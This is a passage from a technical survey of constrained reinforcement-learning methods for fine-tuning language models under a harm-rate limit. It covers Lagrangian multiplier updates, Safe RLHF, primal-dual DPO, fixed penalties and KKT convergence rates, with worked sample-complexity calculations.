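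The algorithms would also be impractical. In each round, the method of Vaswani and colleagues solves an unconstrained problem exactly, which for a language model would mean a perfect fine-tuning run. With ε = 0.05, ζ = 0.1 and a single step per episode, it takes on the order of 4 million rounds. The company would have to keep the model from every round to deploy the mixture.

The settings also differ in what the learner doesn't know. Vaswani and colleagues assume that the reward and cost of every action are known and the transitions are not. When a language model writes a single response, the next state is the old text plus the new token, so the transitions are known exactly. The unknowns are which prompts users will send and what costs the responses will receive. For agents, the transitions are also unknown, since the next state depends on what a website or program returns.

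Assuming a simulator is reasonable for text, because a developer can ask the model to continue from any prompt or unfinished response. It is also reasonable for an agent whose whole environment runs in a container that the developer can save and restore. The assumption fails when the agent sends emails to real people or changes an outside system. Liu and colleagues' method doesn't need a simulator, but it learns by trying unfamiliar actions, so it is poorly suited to those environments.

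The dependence on ε and ζ does carry over. The example with a helpful and a cautious model doesn't use a table of states, and its two options could be finished language models of any size. A training method that guarantees strict feasibility and near-optimal reward on every problem must handle this choice too. If it learns about costs only by scoring rollouts, it needs at least on the order of σ²/(εζ)² of them. Generalising across prompts doesn't help, because the difficulty is measuring one average accurately.

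### Replacing the table with function approximation

Function approximation replaces the table with a formula or a network that covers all states. Liu and colleagues do not address it, but Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024) do in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*. They assume that a fixed list of known features describes every state–action pair and that every policy's expected reward and cost are linear in those features. Their learner, which can return to states it has already visited, finds a strictly feasible, near-optimal policy with a number of queries that grows as 1/ε³ and polynomially in the number of features.

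The number of states no longer matters, but the sample count grows with 1/ε³ instead of the 1/ε² of the tabular case, which makes it 20 times as large at ε = 0.05. The theorem also makes a strong assumption, that the expected cost of every possible policy is linear in a fixed set of features. A developer could use a language model's internal activations as the features, but nothing guarantees that the costs are linear in them, and fine-tuning changes the activations.

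Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, allow a much wider class of policies, including neural networks. Their bound grows as 1/((1 − γ)⁷ε²) and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. It permits a violation of order ε and also includes an approximation error, which depends on how well the policy class can represent the updates the method needs. More samples don't reduce that error. A company that wanted strict feasibility would have to tighten the limit enough to cover both the approximation error and the sampling error, and it would need a ζ large enough to leave room for both.

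## Lagrangian methods with noisy costs

The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues alternates between finding the best policy for a given weight on cost and adjusting that weight. Most constrained fine-tuning of language models follows the same pattern, but with steps that take less compute. The developer improves the policy slightly, measures its cost on a small batch of rollouts, and adjusts the weight. One small batch is weak evidence of whether the model meets the cost limit, but the errors partly cancel over thousands of batches. This gives a guarantee about all the policies in a training run taken together, which is weaker than a guarantee about the final policy.

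### The two updates

Let F(π) be the quantity the company wants to maximise, the expected reward minus the KL penalty, and let J(π) be the expected cost. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(π, λ) = F(π) − λ(J(π) − d).

The multiplier λ sets how much F must rise to offset an increase in the rate of harmful responses. At λ = 5, a change that makes one more response in a hundred harmful is worthwhile only if it raises F by more than 0.05.

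Each training step t has two parts:

1. Improve the policy on reward minus λₜ times cost, which gives πₜ.
2. Draw B rollouts from πₜ, average their costs to get Ĵₜ, and set λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η(Ĵₜ − d)).

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ moves. With a 1% limit on harmful responses, η = 0.1 and 32 rollouts per batch, a batch with one harmful response raises λ by about 0.002, and a batch with none lowers it by 0.001. Optimisation theorists call the policy the primal variable and λ the dual variable, so Lagrangian methods are also called primal-dual methods.

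### Adding up the multiplier updates

Taking the positive part can only make λ larger, so λₜ₊₁ is at least λₜ + η(Ĵₜ − d). Adding up these inequalities over T steps gives

average of (Ĵₜ − d) ≤ λ_T / (ηT),

where λ_T is the multiplier after the last update.

This bounds the measured costs. The true costs differ from them by sampling errors, but the rollouts at each step come from a policy that training had already settled on, so each error has mean zero whatever happened earlier. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences. For costs between 0 and 1, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

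average of (J(πₜ) − d) ≤ λ_T / (ηT) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2BT)).

If one rollout's cost has standard deviation σ, a version that uses the variance replaces the last term with roughly σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/(BT)).

Suppose training takes 10,000 steps with 32 rollouts each and ends with λ = 5. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier term is 0.5 percentage points and the noise term is 0.22 points. If harm rates stay near 1%, the variance version reduces the noise term to about 0.04 points. The noise term depends only on the total number of rollouts, BT, so one rollout per step would give the same noise term over 32 times as many steps.

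The inequality holds for any sequence of policies, including one from a failed training run, where λ keeps growing and the bound grows with it. After training, the company could estimate the violation by averaging the costs in its log. The multiplier is useful for predicting the violation in advance, but only if the company knows how large λ can become.

### How large the multiplier becomes

Suppose πₜ maximises the Lagrangian exactly for the current λₜ. It then does at least as well as the safest policy π_s, whose expected cost is d − ζ:

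F(πₜ) − λₜ(J(πₜ) − d) ≥ F(π_s) + λₜζ.

If no two policies differ in F by more than R, it follows that

J(πₜ) − d ≤ R/λₜ − ζ.

Once λₜ exceeds R/ζ, the right-hand side is negative, so the policy is below the limit and the multiplier falls. With exact costs, λ can therefore exceed R/ζ by at most the size of one update. Noise can push it higher, but at 2R/ζ it falls by at least ηζ/2 per step on average.

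With rewards between 0 and 1 and no KL penalty, R is at most 1. In the earlier example with a 12% limit and a safest model at 2%, R/ζ is 10. Under a 1% limit, ζ is at most 0.01 and R/ζ is at least 100. If λ ended at 100, the multiplier term in the calculation above would be 10 percentage points instead of 0.5, and the company would need 200,000 steps to bring it back down to 0.5.

A larger η would reduce the number of steps but make λ overshoot. When the policy step is exact and λ starts at zero, the average loss in F is at most η/2 times the average of (Ĵₜ − d)², plus a noise term. For costs between 0 and 1, η = 2ε keeps the first term below ε. Training then needs about R/(2ε²ζ²) steps to bring the average violation down to εζ, the tightening that strict feasibility allows. With R = 1, ε = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, that is 20,000 steps, and the noise term falls to the same size with about 60,000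 rollouts in total. The factor 1/(εζ)² from the previous section reappears, but each step here requires the best possible policy for the current λ. In language-model training, a step is only a gradient update, so λ may rise well above R/ζ before the policy adjusts.

Many implementations cap λ. While the cap binds, λₜ₊₁ is smaller than λₜ + η(Ĵₜ − d), so the argument that bounds the average violation by λ_T/(ηT) fails. If λ is stuck at a cap of 5 while the model's harm rate stays at 3%, 2 percentage points over the limit, λ_T/(ηT) still tends to zero. A cap does not change the problem's solution if the allowed range contains an optimal multiplier, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows. Proofs for capped methods compare the actual path of λ with a constant multiplier at the cap, so they require R/ζ, or a bound on it, to be known in advance.

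### The average policy and the last one

The bound applies to the average of the policies, and the last policy can be far from that average. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The unsafe one has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe one has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. The best policy that meets the limit gives the unsafe response with probability p = 0.1.

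Without a KL penalty, the Lagrangian is p(1 − λ) + 0.1λ. It is largest at p = 1 when λ is below 1 and at p = 0 when λ is above 1. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.1 and exact costs, each unsafe policy raises λ by 0.09 and each safe one lowers it by 0.01. The first 12 policies are always unsafe. After that, training repeats a cycle of nine policies that are never unsafe and one that always is. Over 1,000 steps, the average cost is about 0.11, as the bound predicts, but each policy's cost is either 0 or 1. A smaller η shrinks the steps in λ, but the policy still jumps between p = 0 and p = 1.

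This is why the theorems return a mixture of the training policies. Someone who deploys a single policy drawn from the mixture in this example has about a one-in-nine chance of getting one that is always unsafe. Averaging the saved networks' weights instead would produce a new policy, whose cost may be quite different from the mixture's.

A KL penalty smooths the jump. If the model before fine-tuning gives each response half the time, the best policy for a given λ is

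p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 1)/β)).

At β = 0.1, p falls gradually from 50% to 10% as λ rises from 1 to 1.22, so a single multiplier now produces exactly the policy the company wants. Near that point, p changes by −p(1 − p)/β, or −0.9, per unit of λ. With η = 0.1, each update then removes about 9% of the remaining distance to λ = 1.22, and the last policy converges. If β were below 0.0045, each update would overshoot by more than the original distance and the oscillation would return.

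This calculation uses exact costs. With 32 rollouts per step, the noise keeps moving λ. A linear approximation gives the last policy's harm rate a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points around the 10% limit, so roughly half of training runs would end above the limit. To end at or below 10% about 95% of the time, the company would have to aim about 1.9 percentage points below the limit. Reducing η to 0.01 cuts the standard deviation to 0.36 percentage points, but convergence takes ten times as many steps. The total number of rollouts needed to reach accuracy ε again grows as 1/ε².

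### Safe RLHF's moving multiplier

Safe RLHF (2023) updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and makes tokens more likely when the outcome was better than a second network had predicted. The reward and cost models score only complete responses, while the KL penalty applies to every token. The policy update divides the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier λ doesn't cause a large step. At λ = 100, the reward's weight is about 1%.

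In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues set the Lagrange multiplier λ using a moving average of costs, and the lag in that average can make oscillation worse. The method has no formal guarantee, so no theorem accounts for sampling error.

They compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against those of the starting model. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the moving multiplier.

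The two-response example suggests reading this result with caution. With a KL penalty, the best policy under a limit is also the best policy for one particular fixed weight. The moving multiplier is a way to find that weight, which might have been between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, where Dai and colleagues did not test. Adjusting λ is still useful in practice because the company can choose a limit instead of guessing a weight.

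Over three rounds of training, the model's Elo score, a rating computed from human judges' pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. In the third round the model was already fairly safe, and training mostly maintained its harmlessness while improving helpfulness. A multiplier should have this effect when the model satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The gains also reflect new prompts and newly trained reward and cost models in each round, so they don't measure the effect of the multiplier alone.

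### Primal-dual DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. This works because the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), so the difference in reward between two responses can be computed from their probabilities under the policy and π₀.

A constrained version needs the best policy for r − λc, but annotators compare helpfulness and harm separately, so no comparisons exist for the combination. Du and colleagues solve this by rearranging the formula. They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons to get a policy π_r. They then fit a policy π to the harm comparisons, using

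P(y₁ is more harmful than y₂) = σ((β/λ) · [log(π_r(y₁ | x)/π(y₁ | x)) − log(π_r(y₂ | x)/π(y₂ | x))]).

This makes π less likely than π_r to give the more harmful response, by a ratio that grows with λ. The method keeps two models instead of Safe RLHF's three, which saves memory.

After each fit, the algorithm samples N responses from the new policy and collects M human judgments of whether each one is safe. It uses the inverse of σ to convert each response's share of "unsafe" judgments into a cost, then averages the costs over the N responses. It then updates λ, which is capped at 2ρ. Here ρ is a known upper bound on the reward gap between the best policy and a safe one, divided by the safe policy's distance below the limit. After K rounds, the algorithm returns one of the K policies at random.

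The theorem's guarantee accounts for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned mixture's reward loss and violation are both bounded by the sum of three kinds of error: an optimisation error that shrinks as 1/√K, errors in measuring cost that shrink as 1/√N and 1/√M, and an error from learning reward and cost from limited comparisons. The theorem assumes that the true scores are bounded, that human comparisons and safety labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, that some policy lies strictly below the limit, and that every fit finds the exact optimum. It also treats every prompt and response separately. Du and colleagues leave its extension to policies with a limited set of parameters, such as neural networks, to future work.

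Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, 1/ε² responses per round and 1/ε² labels per response. At ε = 0.1 on the cost scale, this comes to 10,000 rollouts and a million labels. The theorem requires an accurate cost estimate in every round, so its N term doesn't shrink as K grows. In the telescoping bound, independent errors average out across steps, so the total number of rollouts grows only as 1/ε².

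The M term is harder to remove, because applying the inverse of σ to a small sample gives a biased estimate. Annotators would label a response with a true cost of −3 "unsafe" 4.7% of the time. With ten labels, there is a 62% chance that none is "unsafe", which makes the estimated cost minus infinity. Limiting the share of "unsafe" labels instead would avoid the problem, since that share is an unbiased estimate even with one label per response.

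The theorem is uninformative for language models because the error from learning the scores can be small only if there are more comparisons than possible prompt–response pairs. Du and colleagues also analyse a version that collects new comparisons during training and favours responses with little data. This removes the dependence on what the original comparisons covered, but the number of rounds must exceed the number of pairs.

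Their experiments test a simpler method. Starting from Alpaca-7B, they mostly fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which required no rollouts to adjust it. One variant started from the λ = 2 model and adjusted λ using a cost model from Safe RLHF instead of people. This took less than an hour on four GPUs and clearly improved the model's scores. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both the fixed and adjusted versions scored higher than every competing method. On Safe RLHF's own test prompts, the released Safe RLHF model scored higher than both. The scores came from Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, so the cost models used for adjustment and scoring share a training method and much of their data.

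### Optimistic updates

Companies deploy the last model from training, so Li and colleagues look for a method whose last policy converges. Ordinary updates can fail to converge because they make the policy and the multiplier λ oscillate. When the policy's cost is above the limit, λ rises and pushes the cost below the limit. Then λ falls and the cost rises again. With finite step sizes, each cycle can end further from the optimum than it began.

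Their example resembles the one above, with a limit of 0.3, β = 0.05 and a starting policy that is already optimal at p = 0.3. With step sizes of 0.6 for both variables, ordinary updates, in which each variable uses the other's old value, diverge. In a linear approximation, the distance from the optimum grows by about 2% per step. It would shrink by about 1.5% per step if the multiplier update used the new policy's cost. Whether the updates diverge therefore depends on their order and the step sizes, even with a KL penalty.

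An optimistic method first takes a trial step from the current policy and multiplier, using the most recent predictions. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step, using the trial values to anticipate how the policy and multiplier will each change as it updates the other. The method converges in the example.

The main theorem shows that the distance to the optimum (the KL divergence from the best policy plus the squared error in λ) shrinks by a constant factor at every step. It assumes bounded scores, a policy that meets every constraint with some margin, exact expectations, exact optimisation over all possible policies, and a starting model that gives every response a probability of at least p_min. For responses of 100 tokens, p_min is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰.

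A second result covers policies with parameters, such as neural networks. It also assumes that small parameter changes have a limited effect on log-probabilities, and that each policy update is, on average, within ε_approx of the exact one. The last policy then converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on ε_approx and p_min. Li and colleagues say that larger batches can make ε_approx as small as desired, but they don't derive a batch size. The multiplier update still uses the exact expected cost, so the theorem doesn't account for sampling error in the measured cost.

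That omission matters because optimism amplifies noise in the short run. In their language-model experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the latest constraint gradient gₜ with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. If the two batches are independent and equally noisy, this has five times the variance of gₜ. At a harm rate of 1% and 32 rollouts per batch, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.9 percentage points. Most of the extra noise cancels at the next step, so it temporarily disturbs λ but does not accumulate.

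They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. They applied the correction only to the multiplier, updated its logarithm to keep it positive, and used ordinary PPO for the policy. To make the ordinary method unstable, they chose large steps, 0.5 for the multiplier and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the policy. The optimistic version met the safety constraint, while the ordinary one became less safe. The optimistic version also had higher average reward and safety scores on test prompts. This supports the idea that optimism helps when steps are too large, but it doesn't show whether optimism would help a company that used smaller steps.

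### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the multiplier update and maximise

F(π) − λ · max(J(π) − d, 0)

with λ fixed. A policy below the limit pays nothing. In the two-response example, any λ above 1 makes p = 0.1 the best policy, so this objective avoids the jump between always and never unsafe even without a KL penalty.

They prove that if no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit. The bound of ε holds because a policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would have a penalty larger than R_max, and so a negative total score, while a policy that meets the limit has no penalty. This argument assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative expected reward.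 If rewards can be negative, a λ of at least 2R_max/ε is enough.

With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.002, λ has to be at least 500. The mixture argument from the previous section gives a better condition when ζ is known. If a policy exceeds the limit by v, mixing in enough of the safest policy eliminates the excess, which reduces reward by less than Rv/ζ and removes a penalty of λv. Any λ above R/ζ therefore makes the optimal policy meet the limit exactly. With ζ = 0.01 and R = 1, a λ just above 100 is enough.

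Both arguments assume that training finds the optimal policy and that the expected cost is known exactly. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, without reference to R_max, so their theorem doesn't cover the models they trained. When they tuned λ between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, remained unsafe. At λ = 30, their cost model classified all responses as safe, but many became much less helpful.

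They also trained a new cost model on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. To separate the cost model's effect from the penalty's, they trained four models and had people judge the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
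| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 percentage points with Safe RLHF's cost model and by 18.3 points with the new one. The method seems to depend heavily on accurate costs, although the comparison has only one model per configuration. In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the full method over Safe RLHF for harmlessness on 677 prompts and preferred Safe RLHF on 455, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, they preferred the full method on 602 and Safe RLHF on 503, with 67 ties. These results combine the effects of the penalty and the cost model.

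A company would have to estimate J(π) from batches, and sampling changes the penalty. With 32 rollouts per batch and a 1% limit, a batch with no harmful responses produces no penalty, but a single harmful response puts the measured rate at 3.1%. For a model exactly at the limit, the measured excess averages 0.72 percentage points, although the true excess is zero. For a model with a harm rate of 0.5%, it averages 0.35 points. This error pushes the model toward safety but lowers reward somewhat, and it grows as batches get smaller. With one rollout per batch and costs of 0 or 1, the penalty is λ(1 − d) times the cost. That is a fixed weight, so without a KL penalty the best policy in the two-response example is again either always unsafe or never unsafe.

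## High-probability convergence to KKT points

Most theorems about Lagrangian training assume that each update finds the best policy for the current multiplier λ. No training method can guarantee this for a neural network. Let F(θ) be the objective and J(θ) the expected cost of a model with parameters θ. Both are nonconvex functions of θ, so they can have many separate peaks, valleys and flat regions. A gradient describes a function only near the current parameters, so gradients alone can't distinguish a local maximum from the global one.

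Theorems about nonconvex training guarantee only that it reaches a point where no small change in the parameters brings a noticeable improvement. In a problem with constraints, this is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point.

### The four conditions

A model is an ε-KKT point if some multiplier λ satisfies all of these conditions:

- **Stationarity:** ‖∇F(θ) − λ∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε
- **Feasibility:** J(θ) ≤ d + ε
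- **Sign:** λ ≥ 0
- **Complementary slackness:** λ · max(d − J(θ), 0) ≤ ε

Stationarity means that any small change that noticeably raises the objective also raises the expected cost, with λ setting the ratio between the two increases. The sign condition rules out points where the two gradients are opposed, because the company could then make the model both more helpful and safer with the same change. Complementary slackness allows a large multiplier only when the expected cost is near the limit. If the harm rate is 0.5%, the limit is 1% and λ is 5, then λ times the gap between the harm rate and the limit is 0.025, which is too large for ε = 0.01. The model could still become more helpful by causing some extra harm while staying within the limit.

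*Adaptive directional decomposition methods for nonconvex constrained optimization* (Shi and Wang, 2025) states the KKT conditions for problems with equality constraints and nonnegative variables. The company's limit can be written in this form as J(θ) − d + s = 0, where the slack variable s ≥ 0 is the unused room below the limit.

The feasibility condition allows the constraint to be violated by up to ε. With a 1% limit and ε = 0.01, a model with a harm rate of 2% can be an ε-KKT point. Training against a tighter limit can remove the excess, but it requires more samples, as derived earlier. The same ε also bounds quantities with different units, so its meaning depends on how the company scales its costs. If the company divided every cost and the limit by 100, even a model that was always harmful would satisfy the feasibility condition at ε = 0.01.

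A model can meet all four conditions and still be much worse than other models. Suppose a model with a single parameter θ gives a helpful, harmless answer with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which earns a reward of 1, and otherwise refuses. At θ = −10 the model refuses 99.995% of the time, and the gradient of its reward is σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), or about 0.000045. With λ = 0 it meets all four conditions at ε = 0.01, even though a large positive θ would earn a reward close to 1 without any harm.

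### When the cost gradient vanishes

Flat regions are more dangerous when θ controls harm. Suppose the model's harm rate is J(θ) = σ(θ) and training has reached θ = 10, where the model is harmful 99.995% of the time. This isn't an ε-KKT point, because the harm rate exceeds the 1% limit by 99 percentage points, but the gradient of the harm rate is again only 0.000045. An algorithm that reduces half the squared violation with a learning rate of 1 would need about 22,000 steps to get from θ = 10 to θ = 0, where the model is still harmful half the time. Shi and Wang call a point like θ = 10 an infeasible stationary point, meaning that the model violates the constraint by more than ε but no small change in the parameters noticeably reduces the violation.

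Sampling makes the problem worse. At θ = 10 the model gives a safe response about once in 22,000 rollouts, so a batch of 32 has a 0.15% chance of containing a safe response. Without one, training has no example of the behaviour it should make more likely. A KL penalty doesn't help, because its gradient contains the same small factor σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)).

A Lagrangian method eventually escapes the flat region, because λ keeps rising while the model exceeds the limit. Suppose each harmful response also earns a reward of 1, the multiplier's step size is 0.1 and the learning rate is 1. With exact costs and gradients, the model leaves the flat region after about 680 steps. By then λ is about 67, and the next few updates move the model to the opposite flat region, where it is almost never harmful and earns almost no reward. λ then falls by only 0.001 per step, so it needs about 66,000 steps to return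 to 1.

Theorems exclude such cases by assuming a constraint qualification, and the common ones exclude different things:

- **Slater's condition** requires some policy that lies strictly below the limit, so that the Slater constant ζ is positive. It excludes limits that even the safest policy can only just meet.
- **The linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ)** concerns the gradients of the constraints that are exactly at their limits. It excludes a gradient of zero, and any gradient that is a combination of the others. Two limits on hate speech and harassment would violate it if their gradients were parallel.
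- **The Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification (MFCQ)** requires one direction that lowers every cost at its limit at the same time. It allows the parallel gradients, because one change lowers both costs. It excludes a model at its limits on both harm and refusals if every change that reduces one increases the other.

The one-parameter model satisfies Slater's condition, since a very negative θ brings its harm rate close to zero. This doesn't help an algorithm at θ = 10, because the condition guarantees that a safe policy exists but not that the local gradient leads towards it.

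The ordinary forms of LICQ and MFCQ don't help much more, because any nonzero gradient satisfies them, even 0.000045. To derive a number of samples, theorists assume strong versions, in which a constant ν > 0 bounds the gradients away from zero everywhere the algorithm may go. In the example, ν is at most 0.000045 if θ can reach 10, and no positive ν works if θ has no upper limit.

Shi and Wang acknowledge how much their results depend on ν. Their limits on the step size and the constraint weight break down as ν approaches zero, and one of their batch sizes contains a factor of 1/ν⁴. They also say that nobody has fully established whether the strong conditions hold in practice.

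Rare harms make ν small even without a flat region. The gradient of the expected cost is the average of c(x, y) times the gradient of log π(y | x). If costs are 0 or 1 and the gradient of log π has norm at most G, the cost gradient has norm at most G times the harm rate. This bound is 0.01G at a 1% limit and 0.001G at a 0.1% limit, so tightening the limit tenfold can multiply a factor of 1/ν⁴ by 10,000.

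### Exact constraints and sampled constraints

In a semi-stochastic problem, the algorithm estimates the objective from samples but can compute the constraints exactly, such as a limit on how far the weights may move from their starting values. According to Shi and Wang's review, solving such a problem usually takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ objective gradients, the same as without any constraint. This falls to order ε⁻³ if the gradient computed from a single sample changes gradually as the parameters change.

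*MoSSP* (2026) describes a penalty method that needs order ε⁻³ objective gradients in expectation if the starting point violates the constraint by no more than order √ε. Curtis, Qu and Robinson (2026) prove in *A Stochastic Proximal-Gradient Method for Regularized Generally Constrained Continuous Optimization* that their method reaches an ε-KKT point within order ε⁻² iterations with high probability, even when the objective gradients are biased. Neither result applies to the company's assistant, because its harm rate is itself an unknown average.

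That makes the company's problem fully stochastic and harder to solve, because the algorithm can only estimate how far it is from the limit and which direction leads back. Results for this case rest on very different assumptions.

Proximal-point methods replace the nonconvex problem with a series of convex ones. According to Shi and Wang, they need order ε⁻² such problems with order ε⁻⁴ samples each, or order ε⁻⁶ samples in total. Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) instead approximates the objective by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones at every step. Shi and Wang put its sample complexity at order ε⁻⁸, but Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026) put it at order ε⁻⁶ in *A Fletcher's Augmented Lagrangian-Based Stochastic First-Order Method for Nonconvex Equality-Constrained Optimization*.

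Penalty methods and augmented Lagrangian methods, which combine a penalty with a multiplier, need on the order of ε⁻⁵ samples. *Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints* (Huang, Zhang and Alacaoglu, 2025) reduces this to ε⁻⁴ for linear constraints, even when the algorithm can only sample the constraints. Cui and colleagues reach ε⁻³ with nonlinear constraints. The table evaluates each rate at two values of ε.

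| Method | Main premises | Rate | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal-point | A start strictly inside the limits | ε⁻⁶ | 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| SQP, as Cui and colleagues report it | Strong LICQ, equality constraints | ε⁻⁶ | 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Penalty and augmented Lagrangian | Constraint gradients that don't vanish, smooth samples | ε⁻⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹³ |
| Huang and colleagues | Linear constraints | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁸ | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ |
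| Cui and colleagues | Equality constraints, strong LICQ, smooth samples and second derivatives | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁸ |

Every rate omits its constant, so these figures are not rollout counts. If the constant for Cui and colleagues were 100 times larger than the one for Huang and colleagues, it would cancel their advantage at ε = 0.01. The constants contain powers of 1/ν, which could be far larger than 100. The last column matters more for a 1% limit, since ε = 0.01 would let the harm rate reach twice that limit.

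The company's limit doesn't satisfy the premise of linear constraints, because training a language model adjusts the network's weights, and the expected cost isn't linear in those. The expected cost is linear in the response probabilities, so the limit would qualify if training adjusted each probability directly.

The method of Cui and colleagues doesn't directly cover the company's limit, because an inequality needs a slack variable that can't be negative. The company could write the slack as u², with no bound on u, but this loses the sign condition. The algorithm could then stop at u = 0 with a model that one small change would make both safer and more helpful. The company could also require a harm rate of exactly 1%, which works if the limit binds but pushes a safer model towards more harm.

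### Why a growing penalty costs more

The gap between ε⁻³ and ε⁻⁵ comes mostly from the weight on the penalty. A quadratic penalty method with an equality constraint maximises

F(θ) − (ρ/2)(J(θ) − d)².

At the maximum, the gradient of this expression is zero, so ∇F = ρ(J − d)∇J. The product ρ(J − d) acts as the multiplier λ, so the remaining violation is J − d = λ/ρ. Some violation remains because the penalty's gradient is zero at the limit d, and the penalty affects the solution only when the model exceeds that limit. To reduce the violation to ε, the company needs ρ = λ/ε, which is 500 when λ = 5 and ε = 0.01.

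Such a large weight multiplies both the sampling noise in the gradient and the curvature of the objective by about ρ, and the higher curvature forces the algorithm to take smaller steps. The best unconstrained methods need a number of samples proportional to Lσ/ε³, where L measures how quickly the gradient can change and σ is the size of its noise. When L and σ both grow as 1/ε, this number grows as 1/ε⁵.

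Huang and colleagues avoid this by keeping ρ constant and using a multiplier to remove the violation. Each iteration updates the multiplier, takes one gradient step from a single sample, and moves a reference point slightly towards the parameters as they were before that step. A quadratic term keeps the parameters near the reference point and makes the problem there convex and easier to follow.

Another option is to penalize the absolute violation with the term ρ|J(θ) − d|. Like the fixed penalty in the previous section, it can enforce the limit without a growing weight, because any ρ larger than the multiplier is enough under a constraint qualification. Shi and Wang use this penalty to measure progress, but it makes the algorithm more sensitive to errors in the measured cost.

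### From the average run to a single run

Cui and colleagues prove their result in expectation. Their algorithm picks one of its iterates at random, and the sum of that iterate's stationarity error and constraint violation is at most ε on average over runs. The sum may be much larger in some runs.

As before, Markov's inequality can turn this into a statement about a single run if the company trains to a target of δε instead of ε. A method with rate ε⁻ᵏ then needs δ⁻ᵏ times as many samples. With δ = 0.05, this is 20³ = 8,000 times as many for a rate of ε⁻³ and 3.2 million times as many for ε⁻⁵.

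This overstates the number of rollouts needed for the method of Cui and colleagues. Their proof also implies that the average squared residual is of order ε². Applying Markov's inequality to the squared residual gives a factor of δ^(−3/2), or about 90 for δ = 0.05, ignoring constants.

The company could also train several times with a target of ε/2, which gives each run at least an even chance of a residual below ε. With five independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. Each run takes eight times as many samples as a run with target ε, so the five together take 40 times as many. For a failure probability of δ = 0.001, ten runs are enough and take 80 times as many samples, whereas applying Markov's inequality to a single run would require a factor of a billion.

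The company then has to find out which run succeeded. If it estimates each run's residual to within ε/2 from fresh rollouts and keeps the model with the smallest estimate, that model's residual is at most 2ε. This takes on the order of 1/ε² rollouts per run, which is few compared with training. But the stationarity error involves a gradient over all the model's parameters, and its noise adds up across billions of them. The company would probably compare harm rates and rewards instead, which checks only the safety part of the guarantee.

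Direct concentration avoids repeated runs by applying a Hoeffding bound to every batch and combining the bounds with a union bound. This increases the required number of rollouts by only a logarithmic factor. In a run of K steps with three estimates per step, ln(3K/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). With K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 13.3 instead of 3.0. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises it only to 17.2.

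### Shi and Wang's method step by step

Shi and Wang prove a high-probability result of this kind for problems with equality and inequality constraints. Each step of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the gradient of the objective, the gradient of the constraint and the value of the constraint from separate batches of samples.
2. Consider only those parameter changes that would remove a fixed fraction of the measured violation if the constraint were linear, and choose the one that best follows the objective's gradient.
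3. Set the step size from known bounds on how quickly the gradients can change, and from the penalty weight ρ, which the algorithm may raise but never lower.

The idea is easiest to see with one equality constraint and exact information. One version of the direction is then

∇F − (∇F · ∇J / ‖∇J‖²) ∇J − α(J − d) ∇J / ‖∇J‖².

The first two terms are the objective's gradient without the part that would change the cost. The last term moves the model back towards the limit, and a positive constant α sets how strongly. Entesari and Fazlyab's correction has the same form whenever it is active.

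The one-parameter model shows why the method needs a constraint qualification. At θ = 10 the first two terms cancel, and the last gives a change of about −22,000α, which far overshoots the −14.6 that would bring the harm rate to 1%. Another version of the direction, which Shi and Wang also allow, doesn't divide by ‖∇J‖² and gives a change of −0.000045α, which hardly moves θ. The strong MFCQ that Shi and Wang assume excludes both failures by keeping ν away from zero.

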